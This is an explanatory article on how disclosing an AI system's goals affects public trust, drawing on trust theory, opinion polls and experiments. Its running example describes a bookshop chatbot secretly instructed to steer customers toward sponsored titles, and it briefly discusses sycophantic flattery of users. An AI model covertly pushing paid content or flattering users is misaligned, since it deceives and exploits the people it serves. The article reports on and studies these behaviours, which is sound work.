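# How transparency about an AI system's goals affects public trust in it

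## What do trust and an AI system's goals mean here?

Public trust in an artificial intelligence (AI) system depends in part on what people believe the system is for and whose interests it serves. Companies publish only some of this information. Researchers in psychology, marketing and computer science have studied what changes when people learn more. Three outcomes matter: whether people say they trust the system, whether they act on its advice, and whether it deserves their trust. One can change without the others, so a person may say she distrusts a chatbot but still buy what it recommends.

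Suppose a reader asks the chatbot on a bookshop's website for a novel to take on holiday. The chatbot asks what she enjoyed last year, suggests a few titles and describes one of them especially warmly. She can check the price and read the first page, but she cannot see whether a publisher paid for that description, and a paid recommendation can look exactly like an honest one to her. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built such a shop for an experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and, in some versions, instructed the chatbot to steer people towards them.

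### Trust and its grounds

Most psychologists use a definition of trust that comes from workplace research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". For AI, this means being willing to depend on a system or its maker without being able to check everything it does. A reader who buys a novel because a chatbot praised it trusts the chatbot in this sense. If she looks up four reviews first, she depends on it much less.

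Trusting someone takes more than being able to predict them. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". His staff can predict exactly how he will react to bad news, so they don't bring him any. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation. People will cooperate with someone they distrust if an outside authority would punish deceit, or if the other party's motives plainly match their own, because then they have little to lose. For example, if a bookshop earned money only when customers finished their books, customers could take its advice without trusting it much.

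What makes one party willing to depend on another? Mayer and colleagues went through the earlier literature, where some scholars had listed as many as ten qualities, and reduced them to three:

- **Ability** is competence in a particular domain. A chatbot may know a great deal about crime fiction and very little about tax.
- **Benevolence** is the belief that the trustee wants to do the trustor good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive".
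- **Integrity** is the belief that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Following a principle consistently is not enough: a firm devoted to profit at any cost has no integrity in the eyes of a customer who rejects that principle.

A perceived lack of any one of these can undermine trust. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, which the model treats as a separate trait of the trustor. The model also predicts that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when people can learn about a stranger's conduct from third parties but have not yet experienced how the stranger treats them, and that benevolence becomes more important later.

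News about a system's goals bears mainly on benevolence and integrity. If the reader learns that publishers pay for placement, she learns that the chatbot's praise may serve someone else, but nothing about how well it knows its catalogue. The payment is a reason to doubt the shop's benevolence, while the shop's openness about it is some evidence of integrity, since its words now match its conduct. The model does not predict which effect is larger, so experiments are needed to find out.

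Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make a system deserve trust, and a system can have them without anyone noticing. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, therefore separates actual from perceived trustworthiness. Engineers can make a system safe and reliable, but they cannot make people see it that way, because people judge it from whatever cues they have. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with actual trustworthiness. Calibration can fail in both directions, and *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses older terms from automation research for the two failures, "misuse" for relying on a system too heavily and "disuse" for refusing one that would help. A fall in trust after a disclosure is often the correct result. If the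 chatbot really does push paid titles, for example, a reader who trusts it less after learning this has become better calibrated.

Some philosophers argue that people can't trust a machine, only rely on it as they rely on a chair, because trust responds to another's good will or commitments and software has neither. Everett and colleagues accept that this may be right but reply that people still treat AI systems as things that have intentions. They cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The objection also matters less here because a company is behind the chatbot, and companies have interests and make promises in the ordinary sense.

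### Four things people call an AI's goals

When people ask what an AI system is trying to do, they may mean any of four things. These can differ greatly, as the bookshop example shows.

**The operator's instructions.** The operator is the business that deploys the model, in this case the bookshop. It steers the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that customers do not normally see. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random in their experiment, so the instruction to promote them was unrelated to which books would suit each customer. This makes it a pure case of a hidden incentive, which is an aim the system serves without its user's knowledge.

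The developer is the company that trained the model, often a different firm from the operator. Some developers publish a **behaviour specification**, an account of the values and conduct they train for, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Suppose the developer in our case promises in its specification that its model will not mislead users. The bookshop may use its system prompt to instruct the chatbot to do something close to the opposite. A customer who has read only the developer's promise then has a mistaken idea of the chatbot, even if the promise was sincere.

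**The developer's own interests.** A developer wants revenue and influence, whatever it writes about its model. Salvi and colleagues point out that large language models, the text-producing systems behind today's chatbots, cost a great deal to train and run, and that usage has grown faster than revenue, which makes advertising attractive. They add that major companies are already trying out sponsored content in AI conversations, after earlier calling advertising in chat a "last resort". But commercial interests don't always give a developer a reason to deceive. A company funded by subscriptions, for example, has a reason to recommend books its customers will enjoy, because it wants them to renew.

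**What the trained model pursues** is the results its behaviour reliably tends towards, regardless of what anyone wrote down. The phrase implies nothing about whether the model has inner wishes. Models are trained through examples and ratings, and the result can differ from what the developer intended. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. If the reader mentions that she has been eyeing a certain bestseller, a sycophantic chatbot says it is perfect for her. The bookshop did not ask for that, and the developer may have trained against it. Neither can establish what the model pursues by rereading their own documents; they have to infer it from how the model behaves over many conversations.

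When a bookshop's AI system greets customers with "I'm here to find you a book you'll love", that sentence may match the developer's specification but conflict with the system prompt, and the model's behavior may differ slightly from both. A stated goal is informative only if people know whether it describes the specification, the system prompt or the model's behavior.

An AI system may also have a goal that it is unable to act on. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), who work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and write mainly about military uses, give an example in *Responsible (use of) AI*. They imagine a rescue robot that finds a victim, announces that it wants to help and then drives past because its programmed route allows no detour. They expect the victim to react badly, and fairly so. They also note that an AI's intent towards a person is harder to judge than another human's,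 because observers cannot tell whether helpful behaviour reflects anything like good will or only the programming. They warn that designers who announce a shared goal need to make sure the system works towards it, or people will conclude that the machine is exploiting them.

### Three kinds of disclosure

"Transparency" can refer to three very different practices. The first, and the subject here, is disclosing an AI system's goals. This includes intent disclosure, which means telling people what the AI has been set up to achieve with them, such as "this assistant promotes books that publishers pay us to feature". The second is disclosing that AI was involved at all, either by telling people that they are talking to an AI (identity disclosure) or by admitting to having used AI for a piece of work. The third is explaining a single output, such as a chatbot's recommendation of a novel that comes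 with the reason "you liked an earlier one by the same author".

The best-known finding on disclosure belongs to the second kind. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran thirteen experiments in which people judged a professor, an analyst, an investment fund or another actor who either did or did not admit to using AI. Those who admitted it were trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the University of Arizona's account of the work, reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants. It says trust fell by 16% among students whose professor used AI for grading, 18% among investors who saw a firm disclose AI use in its advertisements, and 20% among clients of graphic designers. Softer wording did not remove the effect, even when the person said that AI had only proofread the text. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed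 the AI use than when the person admitted it.

These experiments measure trust in the professor or the designer, not in AI, although people cite them as evidence that transparency about AI lowers trust. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann say that they study trust in the people who deploy AI and leave trust in AI itself to others. Their explanation for the loss of trust is also specific to that situation. They asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who shortlists job applicants with ChatGPT, and 76 had concerns about whether this was appropriate. Those 76 wrote that the practice was unusual, that she was "taking the easy route", and that it seemed insincere. A vignette experiment, in which participants judged someone described in a short text, then supported the same explanation, that disclosure lowers trust by making the work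 look unusual, which casts doubt on the person's commitment and authenticity.

None of this obviously applies to the bookshop. Its customers know they are talking to a chatbot, and nobody expects a chatbot to show personal effort, but they don't know who is paying. Even when a disclosure is about AI use, it doesn't always produce the dilemma, as *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* found in a study of readers' responses to AI use in news writing. About two-thirds of its participants said they preferred detailed disclosures.

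Explaining a single output is not the same as disclosing a system's goals. The explanation "Because you liked her last book" can be true and still omit that the publisher paid for the recommendation. Such an explanation mostly helps people judge the system's ability, by showing whether the reasoning holds up, and it tells them about motive only if it includes the motive. Explanations also do not reliably raise trust. Everett and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether people trust a system more when they can follow its workings.

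### How researchers measure trust

The most common way to measure trust is a rating scale. Participants mark how far they agree with statements such as "I am confident in the system", and the researcher averages the answers. The choice of statements matters a great deal for research on goals, because a researcher whose scale covered only performance could disclose a damning motive and record hardly any change in trust. Of the twelve scales that Everett and colleagues tabulate, only six have items on both performance and morality. One of the others has a part labelled "purpose", but its sample item asks whether the system "is programmed specifically to complete this task", and a chatbot built to promote sponsored novels would easily score well on that. Another includes the statement "The developers are trustworthy", which is much closer to the question here.

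Other researchers measure trust by what people do. In the trust game, borrowed from experimental economics, a participant sends money to a partner, who decides how much to send back. The amount the participant sends is the measure of trust. Some researchers have made the partner an AI. But Everett and colleagues point out that an AI is unlikely to value money as a person does, so participants may think quite differently about how tempted it is to keep the money than they would about a human partner.

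Measuring trust by whether people follow advice is closer to everyday use. The researcher records whether participants take a recommendation, hand a decision over to the system or revise their own answer after seeing its advice. Li and colleagues also count reduced oversight, since people who trust a system tend to stop watching it. When the advice concerns a claim rather than a choice, researchers often measure belief shift, which is the change in a person's rating of the claim over a conversation. Someone who rates a claim at 40 out of 100 beforehand and 55 afterwards has shifted by 15 points.

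People can follow advice without trusting its source, so their behaviour is not a more accurate measure of trust than their survey answers. A sound argument can persuade a listener who distrusts the speaker, and a tired shopper may accept a suggestion just to finish. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study, still a preprint, in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. The participants' decisions alone would not have revealed their lower trust in the AI advisers.

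Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert their results into an effect size. A common one is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. For example, suppose two invented groups of shoppers rate their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7. Those who don't know about the sponsorship average 4.6, those who do average 4.1, and the standard deviation in each group is 1.25. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by 1.25 gives a d of 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random shopper from the uninformed group reports more trust than a random shopper from the informed group about 61% of the time, so the groups differ but overlap a great deal.

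Percentage falls like those Ober reports are a different quantity, and they depend on how the researcher numbers the scale. A drop from 5.0 to 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7 is a fall of 16%. If the researcher numbers the same seven points from 0 to 6, the same answers drop from 4.0 to 3.2, which is a fall of 20%.

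## What motives does the public attribute to AI companies?

Most Americans believe that AI companies want to do useful things and also want power for themselves. In May 2026, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 US adults whether AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes (CBS News, 2026). The shares who said yes were 78% for giving companies more power, 78% for replacing human workers, 71% for scientific and medical advances, and 68% for making tasks easier for people. Many people who see a disclosure about an AI system's goals will already hold such beliefs.

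Respondents answered yes or no for each purpose separately, so they could attribute several motives to the same companies. The 78% who named power and the 71% who named science add up to 149%, so at least 49% of respondents must have named both.

| Purpose | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 77% | 75% | 71% | 79% |
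| Replace human workers | 78% | 83% | 79% | 71% | 72% | 80% |
| Make scientific and medical advances | 71% | 70% | 68% | 79% | 65% | 79% |
| Make tasks easier | 68% | 65% | 62% | 76% | 68% | 68% |

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to credit companies with the two helpful purposes, and less likely to say that companies sought power or aimed to replace workers. This pattern would be expected if people's general liking for AI companies influenced all four answers. But among white respondents, 75% of those with a four-year degree said companies aimed to make tasks easier, compared with 64% of those without one, yet graduates were no less likely to see a pursuit of power (82% against 79%, a gap small enough to be chance). People can evidently believe both that a company seeks power and that it makes something useful.

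CBS did not ask about making money, a company's most obvious motive. The published answers also include no "not sure", so the 78% may include many people without a settled view. The phrase "replacing human workers" is ambiguous. In the same poll, 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, and people who expect that result may infer that the companies intend it.

Another survey from the same month, described in Laughlin (2026), *The AI Trust Report*, did include profit. Morning Consult polled 1,048 US adults on 6 May. Only 31% agreed that AI companies "prioritize profit over the public good", and only 30% agreed that they are helping to advance medical and scientific research. The second figure is less than half of what CBS found for a similar idea. Part of the gap probably comes from the format, since people who choose statements from a long list usually endorse fewer of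 them than people who must answer yes or no to each. Comparing statements within the list is safer. Respondents agreed most often with two negative statements, that people have used the companies' products to spread misinformation (39%) and that the products threaten jobs (38%). The most widely endorsed positive statement was that the companies make information easier to access (31%), and 24% agreed that their products help people do their jobs. Far fewer agreed that the companies are sincerely interested in limiting harm (13%) or that their leaders are credible and trustworthy (12%). In Mayer and colleagues' terms, people credit AI companies with ability more readily than with benevolence or integrity.

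### Openness about aims

In Laughlin's survey, 13% of respondents agreed that AI companies are upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products. The other 87% may include people with no opinion, so they can't all be counted as thinking the companies are hiding something. A better measure of active suspicion is the 33% who agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks. Both statements are about risks, though, and a company could be open about its product's errors without disclosing who pays for its recommendations.

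Majorities are larger when pollsters ask about disclosing the use of AI. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 73% of Americans thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, while 13% thought they were doing enough. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, in which 79% said that products and services using AI should have to disclose it.

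That is a demand for identity disclosure. The bookshop from the earlier example could meet it by labelling its chatbot "AI assistant", without telling customers that publishers pay for placement. None of these pollsters asked whether companies are open about what their systems are for. People who want to know that AI is involved may well want to know its purpose too, but the 79% figure doesn't measure that.

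### Companies and their leaders

Americans think less of technology company leaders than of many of the companies themselves. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. Only 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about.

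Registered voters surveyed in May 2026 viewed four of eight AI companies positively but all eight chief executives negatively. The polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 voters by text message and landline and released the results with Veleonis, a consultancy that advises business leaders on public opinion and so has something to gain if they worry about trust. According to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively, by an average margin of 20 points, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI negatively, by between 20 and 42 points. Among the chief executives, Microsoft's Satya Nadella had a net rating of −3 points, Anthropic's Dario Amodei −33, OpenAI's Sam Altman −51 and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg −66.

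When asked which of the eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% of the same voters chose none of them or were unsure. Google led with 10%. Because Veleonis combined "none" with "unsure", we can't tell how many voters reject all eight companies and how many just don't know. The question also asked for a single company, so a voter who trusted Google and Microsoft equally had to pick one or say she was unsure. Still, voters named a single company more readily on other subjects, such as online search, where 54% chose Google.

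Younger adults rank the executives differently. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* reports a survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 by the broadcaster CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab. For each of nine technology leaders, most respondents did not trust that leader to act responsibly on AI. Nadella again did best, with 35% trusting him and 65% not. But Amodei did worse than Altman, with about 76% distrusting Amodei and around 70% distrusting Altman.

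Age may explain some of that reversal, but the wording may also matter. Nadella's two shares add up to 100%, which leaves no share for people with no opinion. When Laughlin reports answers that allow "don't know", 73% of Americans choose it for Anthropic and 44% for OpenAI. A young woman who has never heard of Amodei could reasonably say she doesn't trust him to act responsibly, because she has no grounds for relying on him, but her answer wouldn't show what she thinks he wants.

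Britons and Australians are also wary. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, although tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that about three in five view AI companies unfavourably. Information Age's *Australians may love genAI, but we don't trust it* reports that Australia's privacy regulator found only 4% of people thought AI companies worthy of their trust, compared with 3% for social media companies. The Australian question was part of a survey about privacy, a subject on which people probably view AI companies less favourably than on others.

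Americans distrust AI companies to use AI responsibly, but they distrust some other institutions more. Laughlin calculates a net trust score for each party by subtracting the share of Americans who don't trust it to use AI responsibly from the share who do. AI companies score −14, above large tech companies (−18), news organisations (−22) and the federal government (−28). Only friends, family and the respondents themselves have positive scores, with respondents trusting themselves most (+16).

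### Trends and differences between countries

American opinion of AI has worsened recently. In Laughlin's data, the share who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes worsened in 2026 after two better years, especially among young adults, who became more sceptical about businesses' use of AI, among other things.

Trust in particular brands followed a similar course but never turned negative on average. Laughlin tracks ten AI brands by asking people whether they trust each one "to do the right thing". Average net trust peaked at about 12 points in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 by April 2026. The same polling company recorded this positive score for AI brands and a score of −14 for AI companies within a few weeks of each other. The questions differ, and more than half of respondents had no opinion on the typical brand. Headlines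 about whether the public trusts AI companies can therefore conflict even when each is accurate.

Differences between countries are much larger than these changes. Net trust in ChatGPT, the only AI brand Morning Consult tracks in all 28 countries, ranges from 80 points in Nigeria and 73 in India to 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Laughlin concludes that distrust is almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries. Of the 15 countries with a year-on-year comparison, trust in ChatGPT fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia, which supports this conclusion. The levels of trust support it less well, since Sweden and the Netherlands score about 10, slightly below Britain.

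Other surveys show a similar divide. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports on the public relations firm Edelman's yearly Trust Barometer, in which trust in technology companies fell by 3 percentage points worldwide but rose in China. Trust was about 30 points lower in the United States than in China, and the gap was wider for AI companies. According to Stanford HAI's summary, researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found that 53% of employees said they trust AI for work. Trust was far higher in India, China and Nigeria than in most of Europe and North America, where it was between 40% and 48%.

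Sampling explains some of the large differences between countries. Online surveys in poorer countries reach mainly young, educated city-dwellers, and the Nigerian sample in the Melbourne study was disproportionately urban and educated, although the researchers say the country differences remain after adjusting for age and education. Jones attributes the Chinese result to tight control of information and limited press freedom, which would mean people there hear less about companies' failings.

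Confidence in government may also contribute. Stanford HAI reports that 81% of Singaporeans but only 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Mayer and colleagues' point about outside authorities may apply here, since a Singaporean may count on the state to punish deceit while an American may feel less protected, but the surveys don't test this. The international pollsters also didn't ask the CBS question about motives, so their results don't show whether Nigerians trust ChatGPT because they think well of OpenAI's aims or because they find the product useful.

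### Why people use AI that they distrust

Use of AI has kept rising while trust in it has fallen. About half of US adults now use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), although Pew changed the question slightly between surveys. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from the research organisation NORC, shows that the share who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025.

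Some of this apparent contradiction comes from comparing different people. If half the public uses chatbots and half distrusts AI companies, the two halves might not overlap. YouGov (2026) measured both use and trust among the same respondents in February 2026. It found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it not much or not at all, so at least 21% must belong to both groups. Only 23% used AI regularly, however, and the 63% includes anyone who tried a chatbot twice and disliked it.

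For those who do both, the purpose of use matters. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information, the most common purpose, while 10% use them for emotional support and 4% for companionship. A person who asks a chatbot for a museum's opening hours can check them on the museum's website, so she does not have to trust the chatbot. This explanation fits medical advice less well, since 20% of adults use chatbots for it and many of them can't easily verify the answer.

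People also separate what AI does for them from what it does to society. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports on an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. In that poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally and 49% bad. Two of the motives in the CBS poll, gaining power and replacing workers, mostly threaten society at large. Someone who believes companies have both motives can still benefit from using AI, for example to write a cover letter, and refusing to use it would do little to stop either threat.

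Habit and the lack of alternatives also keep people with companies they distrust. Information Age reports that 10.5 million Australians use ChatGPT, in the year OpenAI joined the country's 20 most distrusted brands. Michele Levine, who heads the research company behind that ranking, said people won't all stop using Google tomorrow, despite growing distrust of it. She expects them to forgive it less and leave more readily once an alternative is useful enough. If she is right, people may not act on their distrust until a rival appears.

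Using AI does not reliably reduce this distrust. YouGov concluded from a December 2025 poll of 1,287 Americans that greater exposure had not led to greater trust. In Britain, ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* (2026) reports research by the consultancy EY in which 74% of respondents had recently used AI but 43% trusted companies that use AI-powered services. The most frequent users were the most concerned. In the Melbourne study, countries with high use of AI at work also have high trust, but its researchers measured trust by asking whether people rely on AI's output and feel comfortable giving it information, which is close to asking whether they use it. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether users believe that the companies mean well.

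### What lies behind the distrust

People might distrust AI companies because they know too little about them, because they believe they know exactly what the companies want, or because they dislike the technology and anyone who sells it. The effect of disclosure depends on the reason. If the bookshop announces that publishers pay to have its chatbot feature certain titles, a customer who had imagined something worse, such as the sale of her private messages, may feel relieved. A customer who always assumed that somebody was paying will have her suspicion confirmed, and one who thinks AI is ruining the book trade may not care who pays.

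There is some evidence for each reason. The many "don't know" answers about individual brands are consistent with a lack of information, and Laughlin found that people who don't use AI give that answer about 20 percentage points more often. The CBS results on power are consistent with a belief that the companies' motives are known, though the lack of a "not sure" option weakens that evidence. A general dislike of AI's effects also seems to influence people's answers to different questions. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults, those who thought AI was poised to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects. Their worry about jobs may lead them to distrust the companies, or the reverse.

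Amodei, one of the executives whom voters rated poorly, called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in a social media post quoted in Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). He wrote that ordinary people "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over", for reasons that go back decades. He did not think a public relations campaign could change this and suggested that actually curing cancer might. Tracing the distrust back decades is convenient for the head of a young company, because it places the cause mostly before his time. It also fits poorly with the co/efficient survey, in which Microsoft and Amazon fare much better than Anthropic and OpenAI. If voters were mainly carrying over an old resentment of the technology industry, the older companies should fare worse. But voters have used Microsoft's and Amazon's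 products for decades, and that familiarity could outweigh a good deal of resentment.

The usual poll questions are too broad to show what motives people attribute to AI companies. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question survey about the heads of major AI companies, leaves respondents to decide whether "trustworthy" means competent, well-meaning or honest. Open-ended interviews reveal more about people's reasons. YouGov had an AI interview Americans about what they want AI companies to know, and found that they consider AI useful but want it safe, transparent and under human control. Because the participants had volunteered to chat with an AI, they probably viewed AI more favorably than most people do.

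Even a survey that asked the same people about motives, trust and their feelings towards the technology would not show which of these affects the others. Someone who thinks OpenAI wants power may distrust it for that reason, or may have distrusted it first. To find out, researchers have to tell a randomly chosen group about a company's aims, then compare that group's trust in the company with the trust of people who weren't told.

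## Does a stated good intention raise trust?

People usually report more trust in a system when researchers tell them it has good intentions. The size of the effect varies a great deal, depending on what the system is free to do and what the researchers compare the good intention with. These experiments test transparency under the conditions most likely to raise trust, because the news is welcome and participants have no particular reason to doubt it.

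### A security robot with good intentions

For *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), Lyons and other researchers showed 320 participants a video of a robot guarding an entrance. The robot checks visitors' credentials, admits those it can verify and sends the others back to a security checkpoint. It also carries a non-lethal weapon, which it uses on one of three visitors, who was working with the researchers. Each participant saw one of eight versions, which combined two levels of reliability with four statements of the robot's social intent.

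Reliability affected both how trustworthy the robot seemed and whether participants were willing to make themselves vulnerable to it. The researchers report an effect of stated intent only on how trustworthy the robot seemed. People may therefore think better of a robot because of its stated aims without becoming more willing to depend on it. The study was too small to settle this, because only about 80 people received each statement, and a comparison between two groups of that size will usually miss a small effect.

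The next experiment did find an effect on trust. Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, recruited 340 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They varied the robot's stated intent and its decision authority, meaning how far it could decide for itself what to do. Participants trusted the robot more when the researchers described it as benevolent than when they described it as self-protective. This comparison doesn't show whether the benevolent description raised trust or the self-protective one lowered it. The self-protective description may have lowered trust because a guard that puts its own safety first is alarming, especially if it is armed.

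The effect of intent also depended on how much authority the robot had, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose, as an invented example, that participants rate their trust from 1 to 7. When the robot must ask a human guard before acting, the benevolent version scores 4.2 and the self-protective version 4.0. When it decides alone, they score 4.8 and 3.8, so the gap grows from 0.2 points to 1 point. Lyons and colleagues concluded that intent may matter most when the robot has discretion to act on it, and in a later paper they reported that the benefit was greatest at the highest level of discretion.

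This makes sense if people use intentions to predict behavior. A visitor whose badge fails to scan has little reason to care about the intentions of a robot that can only call its supervisor, because the supervisor will decide what happens. If the robot can choose between explaining the problem and firing its weapon, its intentions matter a lot. Likewise, a bookshop's promise that its chatbot works for the customer should matter more if the chatbot can order books with the customer's card than if it only gives opening hours. The robot experiments don't test this, but the question has become more pressing now that many companies sell AI agents that act on a user's behalf.

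### Purposes announced by governments and companies

Aoki (2019), in *Do People Trust AI-Powered Chatbots or Human Administrators?*, tested whether a government's stated reasons for introducing a chatbot affect public trust in it. The online survey covered 8,000 residents of Japan aged 18 to 79. Participants read randomly assigned descriptions of a municipal office that planned to answer enquiries by chatbot. The descriptions differed in the subject of the enquiry and in the benefits the office expected.

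In the results, published in 2020, trust rose when the government announced purposes that would directly benefit citizens, such as answering promptly and giving everyone answers of the same quality, but the effects were small. The subject of the enquiry had a larger, moderate effect, with people trusting a chatbot less on parental support than on sorting waste. The announced purposes concern performance as much as good will, so someone who hears that the chatbot will answer promptly may trust it more because she expects better service, without changing her mind about the government's motives. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the announcement could have raised trust through ability rather than benevolence.

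*When citizens meet the chatbot* describes vignette experiments in Estonia on whether people intended to use a government chatbot. Their intention was related to how useful they thought the chatbot was and how much they trusted technology, but not to the amount of information or the chatbot's explainability. This doesn't contradict the Japanese result, because a longer description may not state the chatbot's purpose, and people can trust a chatbot they have no use for.

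Company descriptions produced larger effects. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked 600 people in Singapore to grade imaginary AI companies. Each description had five features, and each feature had a favourable, a middling and an unfavourable version. A company with the unfavourable version of everything received a grade of about 2.9. The researchers then estimated how much each improvement added:

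| Feature | Favourable version | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explains fully how its technology works | 1.82 |
| Benevolence | Envisions benefits for society and listens to customers' feedback | 1.52 |
| Standards | Follows international rather than internal standards | 0.62 |
| Reliability | Technology copes with many complex environments | 0.14 |

The benevolence figure combines the effects of envisioning benefits for society and listening to customers. Participants still rewarded the good aim when the company ignored feedback, but by only 0.69 points, so listening to customers accounted for more than half of the total. The unfavourable version was also unrealistic, because it described a company that does not envision any benefits of its technology for society, and no real company would say that about itself.

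Even the least reliable company made technology that could do its job in standard environments, so the table doesn't show that people care about a company's motives but not about whether its products work. The security robot experiment suggests that participants would have minded a product that failed at ordinary tasks.

Prissé and colleagues also found that benevolence raised trust more when the company explained its technology fully. They interpret this as people trusting a company's official account when its actions support it. But participants only read about those actions in the description, so they could judge whether the description was consistent but not whether the company had done what it said.

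### Good conduct compared with good intentions

The largest effects come from a study that described what an AI system had done rather than what it was meant to do. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested whether a common 12-item trust questionnaire works for AI. If it does, people should score lower on it after reading about an untrustworthy system. In their second study, 270 Americans read about a self-driving car, an airline booking app or an assistant on a website that compares phone plans. The researchers wrote two descriptions of each system, one in which it had high integrity and one in which it had low integrity.

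In the phone-plan story, the reader has used the assistant once before. In the low-integrity version, the assistant had put plans from paying companies at the top of its list without saying so, and the reader paid more than she needed to. In the high-integrity version, sponsorship had not affected the list, and the best plan was at the top. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.83 in the low-integrity version and 5.09 in the high-integrity version, a Cohen's d of 2.48. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random reader of the high-integrity version would report more trust than a random reader of the low-integrity version about 96% of the time. The effects for the car and the airline app were smaller but still very large (d of 1.6 and 1.5).

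Part of this difference comes from the questionnaire. Its items include "The system is deceptive" and "The system has integrity", and someone who has just read that an assistant hid its sponsors would almost have to agree with the first and disagree with the second. The researchers also ran studies with a three-item version that covers only confidence, reliability and trust. Comparing the results for the phone-plan assistant with those from parallel studies, in which it was honest but gave good or bad recommendations, shows how much the choice of items matters.

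| Measure (1 to 7) | Bad advice | Good advice | Hidden sponsors | No sponsor influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, 12 items, first studies | 3.38 | 5.03 | 2.83 | 5.09 |
| Trust, 12 items, repeat studies | 3.45 | 5.05 | 3.19 | 4.79 |
| Trust, 3 items, repeat studies | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.92 | 5.30 |
| Intention to follow advice, first studies | 2.82 | 5.04 | 2.92 | 5.22 |

In the first studies, integrity affected trust more than performance did (2.26 points against 1.65). But in the repeat studies, both effects were 1.60 points on the full questionnaire, and performance had a slightly larger effect on the short one. Intentions to follow the advice also fell by about the same amount in both cases. These results suggest that hidden sponsorship and poor recommendations damage trust about equally. An earlier survey, *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-Based Decisions Across Tasks*, is consistent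 with this. Its participants decided whether to hand control to a simulated drone, and their estimates of its capability and intentions both correlated strongly with how much they said they trusted it.

We can't infer from these results how much a promise would change trust. The reader of the phone-plan story is told as fact, rather than as the company's claim, either that the company was impartial and the plan she chose was the best match for her, or that it wasn't impartial and she lost money. A real customer who reads "our recommendations are never sponsored" on a website doesn't know whether that is true and hasn't seen how the plan turns out, so we should expect a much smaller effect. McGrath and colleagues also note that people's intentions are an imperfect guide to their behaviour, and they did not observe anyone choosing a plan.

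### Sharing the user's values

A system can also seem well-meaning because its values match its user's. *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) described the role of personal values as a gap in research on trust in AI. A recent experiment suggests that shared values influence which AI people want to consult much more than which AI they would let act for them.

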